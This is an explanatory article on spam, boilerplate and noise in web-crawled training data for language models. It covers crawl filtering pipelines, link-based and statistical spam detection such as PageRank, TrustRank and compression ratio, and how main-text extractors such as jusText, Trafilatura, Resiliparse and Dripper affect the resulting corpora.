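# Spam and boilerplate in web-scraped training data and their effects on language models

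## How a web crawl becomes training text, and what spam and boilerplate are

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. A good part of the web exists for reasons other than informing readers. Gambling sites get their names onto other people's pages, shops publish the same product description under hundreds of addresses, and nearly every article is surrounded by menus, cookie notices and lists of related links. Anyone who trains a model has to decide what to do with this material. Search engines had to deal with much of it earlier, so some of the methods for handling it predate language models.

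Web text for training usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has given away copies of web pages since 2008. A crawl is a stored copy of many pages fetched by a program, and Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl. Commercial developers rarely describe their filtering, as *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper for an open corpus of the same name, noted. But *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the filtering steps and counts for the Allen Institute for AI's recent models, which took 76% of their pretraining text from Common Crawl pages.

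### From crawl to corpus

Crawling starts from a list of addresses. Common Crawl's list held about 25 billion in August 2023, and each crawl samples a few billion of them, favouring domains that many other domains link to. A crawler that follows every link tends to end up in link spam or in a crawler trap, a web of connected junk pages that keeps it busy indefinitely. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a single parked domain, full of pages "trying to sell you blenders", can make up 80% of what a trapped crawler fetches. In 2011 the organisation was unsure whether to remove spam at all, since people who build spam filters need examples of it. Avoiding spam is now a priority, and it is the only problem for which staff intervene manually. Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech for researchers who study it.

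For each page, the crawl stores the HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Most of that code is not prose. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed HTML files, which include some metadata, compared with 5.84 tebibytes for the plain text of the same pages.

Extraction turns the HTML into plain text, ideally keeping only the main content. Many early corpora used Common Crawl's own plain-text files instead of running their own extraction. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, compared those files with the output of two dedicated extraction programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, and applied the same quality rules to all three. Both programs raised the trained model's combined benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's files, a large gain for a step that removes no pages.

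Ettinger and colleagues began filtering with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They first dropped pages whose address contained a word on a blocklist of spam and adult terms. Next they removed pages that were very short, very long, low in letters and digits, or full of repeated text. They cut single lines that matched phrases such as "items in cart" and "read more...", and discarded any page with too little text left. They then ran a language identifier, a small classifier that gives each page a score for being English, and removed every page that scored below 0.65. Language identification matters for spam filtering, even though it doesn't measure a page's quality, because rules about capital letters or stock phrases work only in the languages they were written for.

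These rules left about 38.7 billion documents, and deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies, reduced them to 9.7 billion. The developers first removed identical pages, then pages that differed in little more than a header or footer, and finally long strings of text that recurred in otherwise distinct pages.

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides from a page's text whether the page stays. The line and length rules above count as one. Ettinger and colleagues added a classifier, which they trained on instruction data, forum explanations and chatbot conversations as good examples and on ordinary web text as bad ones. They sorted the pages into 24 topics, with 20 quality bands in each, and later drew more heavily on the upper bands instead of using the classifier simply to keep or drop pages. Soldaini and colleagues point out that readers may take "quality" to mean informative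 or well made, but the filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

Developers order these steps differently. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) compares three well-known pipelines. One of them, DCLM, identifies languages and applies its simple rules before it deduplicates, and runs the quality classifier, which takes the most computing time, last, when much less data remains. Ettinger and colleagues moved language identification towards the end for a similar reason, and argue that their rules leave the same pages in any order. That is true of rules that keep or drop whole pages, but order can matter when a step edits pages. If extraction strips the menus first, two copies of an article on different sites can become identical, and deduplication then catches a pair it would otherwise have missed.

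### From corpus to model

A model reads text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Byte-pair encoding, the common way of choosing tokens, starts with single bytes. It merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. A gambling slogan that is frequent enough in the sample becomes a token, as *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cleaning the corpus later does not remove such tokens, since developers often reuse an older model's vocabulary. Olmo 3, for example, uses one derived from a 2023 OpenAI vocabulary.

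Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that really does come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the real token would have been more probable. The measure of error is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

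Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The training loss has no term for truth, authorship or usefulness. A token in a casino advertisement has the same weight as a token in an encyclopedia, and no one labels the text to tell the model which is which. Advertising copy is also formulaic, so a model can often reduce its loss on such text quickly. The damage is limited because the model learns to predict each token from the text before it. It therefore learns from advertisements mainly how advertisements continue, and a physics question does not much resemble the start of one. This protection is weakest when a single page mixes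 advertising with other content.

After pretraining, a base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that behaves as intended. Baack describes a well-known version in which paid workers rank several answers to the same prompt and write model answers. The developers of Olmo 3 trained it to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training the larger model took roughly 56 days, with about 47 spent on pretraining and two short follow-up stages, and about nine on post-training. An experiment on a base model therefore does not show whether an effect of junk persists in the assistant that people use.

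### What counts as spam

Search Engine Watch's *Learning About and Understanding Web Spam* reproduces a 2005 abstract in which Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina describe web spamming as action meant to trick search engines into ranking pages above their merit. Google's current spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search results. A training corpus needs a broader definition, because text can be worthless to a model whether or not it ever fooled a search engine. In this broader sense, spam is web text that someone makes to gain traffic, ranking or sales by deception or mass production, rather than to inform a reader. Filters can't observe that motive, so they all rely on signs of it.

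Keyword stuffing is the crudest kind of spam. The page repeats a search phrase until it sounds absurd, or lists every city its owner wants to rank for. A link farm is a group of sites that link to one another to raise the ranking of some of them. The links affect rankings through the HTML, but extraction usually keeps a link's words and drops its address, which leaves a list of disconnected phrases in the corpus.

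Copied and generated articles are harder to recognise. Google's examples include pages that republish another site's text with synonyms swapped in, stitch together passages from several sources, or are produced in bulk with generative AI. Much of this text is grammatical and stays on one topic, so rules about punctuation or repetition don't catch it.

Comment spam appears on otherwise legitimate pages. In Google's example, a forum user called Paul writes "Thanks, that's great info!" and signs with a string of phrases about the best pizza in San Diego. Adult and gambling advertising turns up in all of these forms, and also on domains and sites set up for other purposes. Google mentions casino content on an elementary school's former domain, which someone bought after it expired, and a "best casinos" page on a medical site. A licensed casino's home page is not spam merely because it is about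 gambling, but a blocklist of gambling words would remove it too.

The last kind is links and phrases that intruders hide on hacked sites. They may make the text white on a white background or use styling code to move it off the screen, so that neither the owner nor visitors notice it. Baack notes that Common Crawl keeps a page's HTML but no separate styling. An extraction program working from this copy often cannot detect that a passage was invisible, so it extracts the passage as ordinary text.

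Comment spam and hidden links are injected text, meaning text that someone other than the author has put into a page. Distinguishing injected text is useful because the rest of the page may be good.

### Boilerplate, noise and toxic text

Boilerplate is text on a page that is not its main content, such as menus, footers, cookie notices, copyright lines and lists of related articles. It usually isn't meant to deceive, and visitors need it to find their way around, but it is very repetitive. When Soldaini and colleagues removed paragraphs that recurred across their crawls, they cut about 70% of all paragraphs, most of them headers and navigation. Text is spam because of its purpose and boilerplate because of its position on the page, so one passage can be both. For example, links that a company spreads through the footers of many unrelated sites are boilerplate, and Google also lists them as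 link spam.

The literature uses "noise" loosely. *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-mined Corpora* (Perełkiewicz and Poświata, 2024) uses it for irrelevant or misleading information in general, which includes most spam. It is more helpful to define noise narrowly, as text that carries no message and that nobody intended anyone to read, such as garbled characters, stray code or long rows of dashes. The review cites an analysis of six large corpora in which repeated punctuation and HTML tags were among the most frequent sequences. A page of machine-made gibberish with search terms scattered through it is a borderline case. A reader would call it noise, but it is spam because somebody built it to attract searches.

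Toxic text insults, threatens or demeans people, and many filters also count sexually explicit text as toxic. Soldaini and colleagues, who note that the term has no single definition, trained one classifier for hate and another for explicit content and ran both separately from their quality rules. This makes sense because toxicity and spam can occur without each other, as in a sincere racist forum post or a polite page selling fake watches. Advertisements for pornographic sites are both spam and explicit. A word list that removes them will probably also remove pages on sexual health, which are neither spam nor toxic.

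### A news page in mC4

mC4 is a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, a sibling of the English corpus C4. Zhang and colleagues found in it a page from a Chinese news site, with a timestamp of 18 October 2019. Most of the page is normal. Its beginning and end are full of gambling phrases, and one of them, 大发快三, the name of a lottery game, occurs 67 times.

Such a page can get through the filters. Its address contains no gambling term for a blocklist to match, and its language is plainly Chinese. A classifier that scores the page as a whole may pass it because it contains a real article. A rule against repetition may or may not catch it, depending on the article's length. Extraction has the best chance of removing the spam phrases, since they appear where a menu and footer would, but a program that looks for dense runs of words could mistake them for content.

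The stored text alone doesn't show who put the phrases there. An intruder may have added them, the site's owner may have sold the space, or a gambling business may have bought an expired domain and kept an old article as cover. Only the first is clearly injected text. In all three cases, the person cleaning the corpus can delete the page and lose the article, keep it and train on the slogans, or find a way to remove the slogans from both ends.

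### What leftover junk can change

If the page stays in the training data, it could affect the model's capability, output or values, and each calls for a different measurement. Capability is the model's knowledge and the accuracy of its answers, which researchers measure with benchmarks or with loss on clean text. The gain from better extraction in *DataComp-LM* is a gain in capability. Output is what the model emits, for instance whether a gambling slogan appears in an answer that has nothing to do with gambling. Values are what the model prefers, endorses or refuses, for instance whether it would recommend an online casino to someone who asks how to pay off a debt.

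A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A model's tendency to produce Chinese casino names would barely affect its score on an English benchmark, and a model could stop producing them and still be too favorable to casinos. Zhang and colleagues offer the news page as a partial explanation of one effect on output. They suggest that spam phrases follow one another so regularly in pretraining text that the model learns to associate them, and that later training never deals with them, so a prompt containing one phrase brings out others. The mechanism is plausible, but they checked it directly on only this one page.

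A filter strict enough to remove most spam also removes legitimate pages that share its words or layout, and loosening the filter to keep those pages leaves more spam in the training data. According to Perełkiewicz and Poświata, the cleaning of C4 was too strict and removed too much text on sexual orientation, science, medicine and health, as well as text in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English.

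## Finding spam sites with links and page statistics

Search engines fought spam because it frustrated their users and wasted their computing power. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) estimated in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* that an engine that ignored spam would use about a seventh of its resources on worthless pages. Researchers looked for evidence of spam in the links between sites and in the statistics of a page's text and address. People who clean training data have borrowed from both approaches, but mistakes have different consequences for them than for search engines.

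### PageRank and the link farm

PageRank, the algorithm that Google started with, scores a page by the links it receives. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page links to many others. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page p as:

r(p) = α Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over all pages q that link to p. ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is a damping factor, usually 0.85. The last term gives every page the same small score whether or not anyone links to it. Multiplying all scores by N makes them easier to read, because the average page then scores 1 (if every page links somewhere) and the last term becomes 0.15.

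Suppose a spammer builds 1,000 pages that each contain one link, to a target page, and the target links back to all 1,000. Nobody else links to any of them. If t is the target's score and f the score of each farm page, then:

f = 0.15 + 0.85 × t/1,000

t = 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × f

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = 127.65 + 0.7225t, so t is about 460 and f is about 0.54. The target scores 460 times the average without any links from outside. Without the links back, it would score only about 128.

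The farm's 1,001 pages have a total score of 1,001, the same as any 1,001 average pages, but the links concentrate almost half of it on the target page. Each additional farm page adds about 0.46 to the target's score. A spammer can therefore raise that score as high as they like by generating more pages, which a program can do at almost no cost.

### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues observed that people who run good sites seldom link to spam, so a link from a reputable site is evidence that the linked site is good. Spammers routinely link to good sites, so a site's links to reputable sites don't show whether it is spam. Their algorithm, TrustRank, starts with a small set of sites that a person has checked and passes trust along links from those sites to others.

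The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. To find seeds, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which ranks highly the sites from which one can reach many others. The top of this list was full of spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and so their sites linked to all the sites it listed. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi then inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable body, such as a government office, university or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

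The trust calculation is PageRank, except that the constant term goes only to the 178 seeds, in equal shares, and every other site starts with zero trust. In each of 20 rounds, a site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to, and damping removes 15%. Trust therefore shrinks with distance from the seeds, and a site that links to hundreds of others passes little to each.

This means the farm's 1,000 pages no longer receive 0.15 each, so the target's score is zero unless a trusted site links to it. If the spammer does obtain such a link, exchanging links with the farm still multiplies the trust from that link by about 3.6. But the multiplier is the same for ten farm pages as for a thousand, so building more pages doesn't raise the target's score.

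To test the result, the researchers sorted the sites into 20 tiers, each with 5% of the total PageRank, and drew 50 sites from each. They could use 748 of the 1,000, and 135 of those were spam. Under ordinary PageRank, spam made up almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest tier and about half of those in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five tiers contained almost no spam. TrustRank's results were much less impressive further down. Good sites made up 86% of the sample in its top ten tiers, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and 45% of the good sites fell below those tiers.

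The main weakness is in scoring sites that no other site links to. There were 13.2 million of these, more than a third of the total, and all except any seeds got a trust score of zero, whether they were hobby pages or new spam sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this critical, because unlinked sites rank low in search results anyway. That reasoning does not apply to a training corpus, where every token has the same weight.

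TrustRank also ranks some spam too highly. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, or set up a "honey pot", such as a copy of some Unix documentation that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam. In the paper's worked example of seven pages, one careless link from a good page lifts a bad page above a good one. Gyöngyi, who checked the sampled sites by hand, could not classify 43 of them, mostly East Asian sites, because they had no English translation.

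### Oddities of servers and pages

Mass-produced spam can also be detected through statistics other than links. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) argued that machine-generated pages differ measurably from the rest of the web, so extreme values of many properties usually point to spam. The same researchers list these properties in a 2006 patent application, *Content evaluation*. Spam sites tend to have long host names (the part of a web address that names the site) with many dots, dashes and digits. Thousands or even millions of these names can lead to one numeric internet address, which means one machine. Other signs are a server whose pages all have nearly the same number of words, and large clusters of near-identical pages. The researchers acknowledge that some outliers are valid, such as a community site that has many host names at one address because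 it gives each member a personal one.

Ntoulas and colleagues, including the same three researchers, examined the text of pages. They took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine, judged each by hand, and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. They then checked how often spam occurred at different values of each signal.

| Signal | Typical page | Suspicious value | Spam among pages with that value |
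|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | about 5 | 24 or more | more than half |
| Average word length | 5 characters | 8 characters | 50% |
| Average word length | 5 characters | 10 characters | all sampled pages |
| Compression ratio | 2.1 | 4.0 or more | 70% |

The compression ratio is the size of a page divided by its size after the program gzip compresses it. Gzip replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its first occurrence, so a page that repeats its keywords many times shrinks a lot. A high average word length comes from spammers running words together, as in "freemp3", to match searches typed without spaces. Long titles come from spammers filling them with keywords because some search engines gave words in titles extra weight.

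The word statistics catch text that no one composed. A program that picks words at random from a dictionary uses too few of the very common ones, such as "the" and "of". A page that contains three quarters of the 500 commonest English words is suspicious for the opposite reason, since few normal pages need so many of them. The researchers also measured how predictable each word is from the two before it:

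−(1/k) Σ log p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁)

Here k is the number of three-word sequences on the page, and p comes from counts over the whole crawl. This is the same formula as a language model's training loss, except that each word is predicted from only the two words before it. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale, with random text unusually hard to predict and repetitive text unusually easy.

Compression was the best single signal, but a classifier using it alone found only 27.9% of the spam. It misclassified 12.0% of all pages, only slightly better than the 13.8% error rate from labeling every page legitimate. Combining all the signals in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on their values, raised the share of spam found to 82.1%. The best version, which combined the votes of ten trees, found 86.2% and wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 legitimate pages (1.3%).

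Removing everything this classifier flagged would have reduced spam from 13.8% of the pages to about 2.2%, but at the same error rate a crawl with a billion legitimate pages would lose 13 million of them. The results cover only English pages. The researchers write that their findings roughly held for French and German, but give no figures.

### Spam scores for ClueWeb09

ClueWeb09 is a crawl of about a billion pages from early 2009, half of them in English. Research groups used it that year at TREC, an annual comparison of search methods. When their systems searched the full English part, on average only a quarter of the first ten results were relevant. In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) suspected that spam was the cause. They judged 756 pages from the top results of one of their own search methods, and 81%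 were spam.

Their filter reads the first 35,000 bytes of a page as raw data, without trying to find words or links, and notes which four-byte sequences occur. Each sequence has a weight, and the page's score is the sum of these weights, which estimates the log odds that the page is spam. Training raises the weights of sequences that occur in spam examples and lowers the weights of those that occur in legitimate ones. An ordinary PC scored all 500 million English pages in about 48 hours.

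The training examples came from an older, labelled British collection, the 756 judged pages, and a set that needed no human judgment. For this last set, Cormack and colleagues ran the 1,000 most popular searches of 2008 and labelled the top ten results of each as spam without checking them, reasoning that spammers would target those searches. They used pages listed in the Open Directory as the legitimate examples.

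They measured each filter by AUC, the chance that it gives a random spam page a higher spam score than a random legitimate page (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The filter with automatic labels reached 0.88, the one with old British labels 0.94, and an average of all three 0.95.

Dropping the 70% of pages with the worst scores improved nearly every search system. For one simple method, the share of relevant results in the top ten rose from 8% to 44%, above the 41% achieved by the best unfiltered system. A system's results before filtering did not predict its results afterward, so spam had affected the original results more than any difference in search technique. One of the few systems that did not improve had returned only Wikipedia pages.

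These scores are percentiles, so they rank pages against each other but do not give the probability that a page is spam. The 70% cutoff therefore does not mean that 70% of ClueWeb09 was spam. It worked for search because a search needs only ten good pages, and if the filter removes one, there is usually another. Applying the same cutoff to a training corpus would remove 70% of the pages, including many legitimate ones.

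### Why quoted spam rates differ

The British collection that Cormack and colleagues used, WEBSPAM-UK2006, has a successor called WEBSPAM-UK2007. In both, volunteers and researchers labelled hosts from the .uk domain as spam or not. *Web spam*, by Kilgarriff and Suchomel, reports that 26% of the labelled hosts in the 2006 set are spam, compared with 6% in the 2007 set. They recommend the 6% figure because the labelled hosts in the 2007 set are a uniform random sample of a crawl and those in the 2006 set are not.

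The reported share of spam varies even for the same set. *The Classification Power of Web Features* (Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues, 2014) gives 19.8% for the 2006 set and 5.3% for the 2007 set. Cormack and colleagues took one page from each labelled host they used in the 2006 set and got 767 spam pages and 7,474 others, or 9% spam. Presumably each paper counted a different subset of the labels.

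Measures of how much spam a crawl contains also depend on whether they count hosts or operators. Erdélyi and colleagues describe a 2010 crawl of 190,000 hosts in the .eu domain in which one IP address served 3,544 hosts of a single spam farm, and a handful of such addresses accounted for over 10,000 spam domains. Those domains are a noticeable share of the crawl, but a few people might run all of them.

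Ntoulas and colleagues found that 13.8% of English pages were spam in a crawl from which Microsoft's software had already removed some spam. In the same crawl, about 70% of .biz pages, about 25% of French pages and none of the sampled .edu pages were spam. A corpus with a different mix of domains and languages will start from a different spam rate.

None of these figures measures spam's share of tokens, which matters most for training. Ntoulas and colleagues found that spam was more common among longer pages, so its share of the words in their crawl was probably higher than its share of the pages. A spam rate for a corpus is informative only if it comes with the sampling method, the unit counted, the definition of spam and the filters already applied.

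### What carries over to training data

Spam detection can work without link addresses, which extraction usually discards. Erdélyi and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.893 on the 2007 set using no link data, only features that were quick to compute from a sample of each site's pages. Adding all their other features, including computationally heavy measurements of how links changed over time, raised it only to 0.9. The winner of the 2008 competition on the same data had scored 0.85, and much of the gain since then came from better machine learning. Links may be more useful in languages without good text features. In a 2010 competition, a team that used only links between hosts got the best French and German results.

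Address blocklists, such as the one at the start of the Olmo 3 pipeline, have carried over most directly to filtering training data. They take little compute because the program doesn't have to open the page, and they work because spammers put their keywords in the address. Gyöngyi and colleagues give the example of the host buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case.camerasx.com, from a time when many search engines gave extra weight to words in host names. A list of specific bad domains is more precise than a list of words, which also blocks legitimate sites, but it goes out of date. Kilgarriff and Suchomel cite preliminary evidence that hosts and domains change very quickly, and suggest that text-based methods may stay valid for longer. Neither kind of list catches spam on hacked legitimate sites, such as a casino page on a medical site.

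Link counts affect the data even earlier, when Common Crawl chooses what to fetch. Like PageRank, it favours domains with many incoming links, but it doesn't start from hand-checked seed sites as TrustRank does. This should keep out a lot of junk that few sites link to, but link farms are built to look popular. The approach also shares TrustRank's weakness of overlooking good sites with few links. Baack points out that domains of digitally marginalised communities are less likely to be crawled, and later filters can't recover pages that were never fetched.

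Linguists encountered spam in their web corpora before most developers of language models did. Kilgarriff and Suchomel compared two English web corpora that they had collected in the same way, one from 2008 and one from 2012, and spam was the most striking difference. The word "jewelries" rose from 35 occurrences to about 18,000, a more than hundredfold increase after adjusting for corpus size. Of the 100 dictionary words whose use had grown most, 96 were strongly associated with spam.

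These corpora had already been through the usual filters, which check for common words and a plausible share of grammatical words. Those filters catch gibberish, leaving the spam that reads most like real text. Some of it also escaped deduplication because a program had replaced words with synonyms. Filtering out odd vocabulary instead is risky because it could remove honest writing along with spam. Kilgarriff and Suchomel could not tell whether forms such as "comfortableness" came from software, people writing in a second language or a regional variety of English.

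Search engines and training corpora differ most in how they can treat an uncertain page. A search engine can move the page down the list, where it does little harm and users who want it can still find it. Cormack and colleagues raised the average share of relevant pages in the top 30 from 26% to 39% by moving likely spam down instead of deleting it. A corpus has no ranking, so each page is either in the training data or not, although developers can include doubtful pages less often, as Olmo 3's did with lower-quality bands. A threshold taken from search research therefore needs to be tested again, with a count of the legitimate text it removes.

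### Machine-written content farms

Content farms, sites that publish large numbers of articles mainly to bring visitors to advertising, are older than language models. Kilgarriff and Suchomel describe content farms that paid people poorly to write the articles. The articles were coherent, and Kilgarriff and Suchomel were unsure whether a linguistic corpus should exclude them.

Spammers were already generating grammatical pages by machine in 2005. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes pages from a few servers in Germany that a program had assembled from well-formed German sentences. These pages would pass a grammar check, but the sentences came from a fixed collection, so a search for phrases repeated across pages can find them. Spam from a language model need not contain such repetition, because the model writes new sentences.

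All the accuracy figures above come from crawls made between 2003 and 2010, so they don't measure how well the same signals detect articles written by language models in 2026. Several of the signals will probably fail, because a fluent generated article compresses about as well as any other prose and has a normal share of common words. The predictability measure will probably do worst, because language models are trained to assign high probability to ordinary text, and the text they write tends to be probable too.

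Signs of mass production are more promising. Someone who publishes 100,000 articles still needs domains and servers, and will probably reuse page templates. Many host names on one machine, pages of suspiciously uniform length and sudden bursts of new links could all reveal a spam farm, even if its articles are well written. These signals are imperfect too, since large hosting companies put many unrelated, legitimate sites on one address.

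A practical solution is to label a fresh sample that includes machine-written pages and test the filter on it. Labeling can be quick. Cormack and colleagues judged their 756 pages in two hours and twenty minutes, and a filter trained on those pages alone reached an AUC of 0.92. Fluent spam will take longer because a person has to read it to notice that something is wrong, as Kilgarriff and Suchomel found with their own examples.

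## Separating a page's main text from menus, notices and advertising

An extraction program divides a page into blocks, such as paragraphs, headings, lists and tables, and keeps or drops each one. This lets it remove a menu and leave the article, which a filter that keeps or drops whole pages can't do. The program can mistakenly keep boilerplate or drop main text. Researchers measure the first error with precision, the share of the extracted text that belongs to the main text, and the second with recall, the share of the main text that the program extracts.

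Extraction can remove the advertising around a legitimate article, but not spam that is itself the main text. On a page that sells fake watches, for example, a perfect extractor would keep the whole sales pitch.

### Text density and link density

Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl described two measurements for this task in 2010, when they built an extractor called Boilerpipe. Link density is the share of a block's words that are part of a link:

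link density = linked words / all words

Text density is the average number of words per line after a program has wrapped the block's text at 80 characters. The last line is usually only partly full, so the calculation leaves it out unless it is the block's only line:

text density = words on the counted lines / number of counted lines

If every word has five letters, 13 words fit on a line. A 120-word paragraph then fills nine lines with three words left over, so its text density is 117/9 = 13. If three of its words are linked, its link density is 3/120 = 0.025.

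A 20-word menu in which every word is a link has a link density of 20/20 = 1. Its text density depends on how the program divides it into blocks. If the menu has ten two-word entries and each is its own block, each block has a text density of 2. If the whole menu is one block, 13 words fill the first line and the text density is 13, the same as the paragraph's, but the link densities still differ.

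Neither measurement works well on notices written as prose. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about coconut sugar that contains a 13-word notice about affiliate links. If only the word "disclosure" is linked, the notice has a link density of 0.08, which is low enough to be mistaken for main text. The paper's method compares the meaning of each passage with the page's title and description, and with a list of known kinds of notice. On about 200 hand-labelled pages, it reached a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.84. Readability, the kind of program behind browsers' reader views, scored 0.57 and 0.94, so the paper's method let through less unwanted text but lost more of the main text.

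### How jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse work

Developers of large open corpora have mostly relied on three free rule-based tools. Nemotron-CC's used jusText, FineWeb's used Trafilatura and DCLM's used Resiliparse.

jusText looks at each block's length, its link density and its share of stopwords, or very common words. It keeps long blocks with many stopwords and few links, and a second pass settles doubtful blocks by looking at their neighbours. The rules favour full sentences, so jusText tends to drop tables and code. A row of casino names has hardly any stopwords, so it would probably go too, even without links.

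Trafilatura applies a series of rules about HTML elements and can fall back on jusText or Readability when those rules fail. It is also designed to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse, written for speed, uses simple rules about HTML tags and text patterns. DCLM's developers chose it because it ran eight times faster than Trafilatura with equally good benchmark results, as Freeburg (2026) recounts in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*.

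Of the three, Resiliparse tends to keep the most text and jusText the least. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran all three on the same Common Crawl pages, then applied the same filters and deduplication. This left 193 billion tokens from Resiliparse, 135 billion from Trafilatura and 124 billion from jusText. The order can change with the filter, though. Nemotron-CC's developers picked jusText because it yielded more high-quality tokens than Trafilatura.

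Removing more of a page does not guarantee cleaner text. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) compared several extractors on 71 news pages whose article text people had checked. Trafilatura had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.93. jusText had 0.91 and 0.89, so it lost more of the articles and still let through more boilerplate. Boilerpipe did worse than both, at 0.82 and 0.83. News pages are among the easier pages to extract text from, since most consist of a single article in ordinary paragraphs.

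### The same crawl gives three different corpora

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the surviving pages differed far more between extractors than the token counts did. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. The quality classifier reads only the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing paragraph can move a page across the threshold. Some of the difference is also due to chance, because deduplication may keep different copies of the same article in different versions of the dataset.

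The choice of extractor affects some sites much more than others. On 27% of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. The choice therefore partly determines which sites the model learns from.

Li and colleagues then combined the versions, keeping every page that survived in at least one of them. In their largest test, this raised the yield by 46%, from 386 billion tokens with Resiliparse alone to 565 billion. They reached their headline gain of 71% by also loosening the quality threshold for the Trafilatura and jusText versions, keeping the top 15% of pages instead of the top 11%. A second round of deduplication removed 7–8% of the combined text and left a gain of up to 58%.

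The extra text did little harm. The combined benchmark score was 47.6 with the 71% gain and 47.4 with Resiliparse alone, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The score on MMLU, a test of exam-style knowledge, fell from 52.9 to 50.8. Loosening the threshold for Resiliparse alone to get about as many tokens lowered the MMLU score further, to 47.4.

More text helps most when a developer has too little. In a test with a quarter of a small pool of pages, a model trained on the Resiliparse text, repeated 15 times, scored 30.8, while a model trained on the combined text, repeated about nine times, scored 33.5. With the whole pool, the gap nearly disappeared.

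Combining extractors gives spam more chances to enter the corpus, a drawback that benchmarks don't measure. A page is included if any one of its three versions passes the filter. Li and colleagues warn that wider coverage may also bring in more harmful text, personal information and copyrighted material. Measuring spam in the combined corpus requires a new sample, because a sample from one version leaves out the pages that only the others let in.

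### Tables and code

The three tools treat tables differently. jusText usually deletes them. Resiliparse puts spaces between the cells and sometimes runs columns together. Trafilatura writes tables in Markdown, a simple notation that separates columns with vertical bars, but it can lose the contents of cells.

To test whether the choice of extraction tool matters, Li and colleagues collected pages with real data tables and extracted the pages with each tool. They mixed one part of the extracted text with four parts ordinary web text and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the result. For pages with code, they ran a similar experiment but continued training an existing model. WikiTableQuestions tests models on questions about Wikipedia tables, and HumanEval tests them on writing short working programs.

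| Extractor for the added pages | WikiTableQuestions (%) | HumanEval, five languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| Trafilatura | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| No such pages added | 1.1 | 22.5 |

The model trained without table pages came last in its column, even though it had twice as much training as the other three. For code, using the jusText version of the pages was worse than using no code pages, presumably because jusText kept the text around the code and dropped the code itself. Trafilatura kept some code blocks but removed their line breaks and indentation. When the researchers trained models from scratch, adding code pages did not help with any of the extractors, so the code result depends on the training stage.

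A developer who has used the wrong extractor can repair some of the damage later. Li and colleagues redid the last part of an existing model's training with Resiliparse's version of the table pages mixed in. The model's score on table questions rose from 5.0 to 22.4, while its MMLU score fell by about one point.

### Labelling blocks with a small language model

Rules based on density and tags can't account for what a block means. A large language model could read the whole page and write out the article, but this would cost too much for billions of pages, and the model might add text that isn't on the page. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small model to label the blocks.

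Their program first deletes scripts, styling and most of the information inside HTML tags, which shortens the average page from 44,590 tokens to 6,960. It then splits the page into numbered blocks where a browser would start a new line, but keeps each list and table whole. A model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block "main" or "other", and the software prevents it from producing any other output. The program then copies the "main" blocks from a fuller version of the page, so the model cannot add text of its own. To create training data, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, label 986,442 pages.

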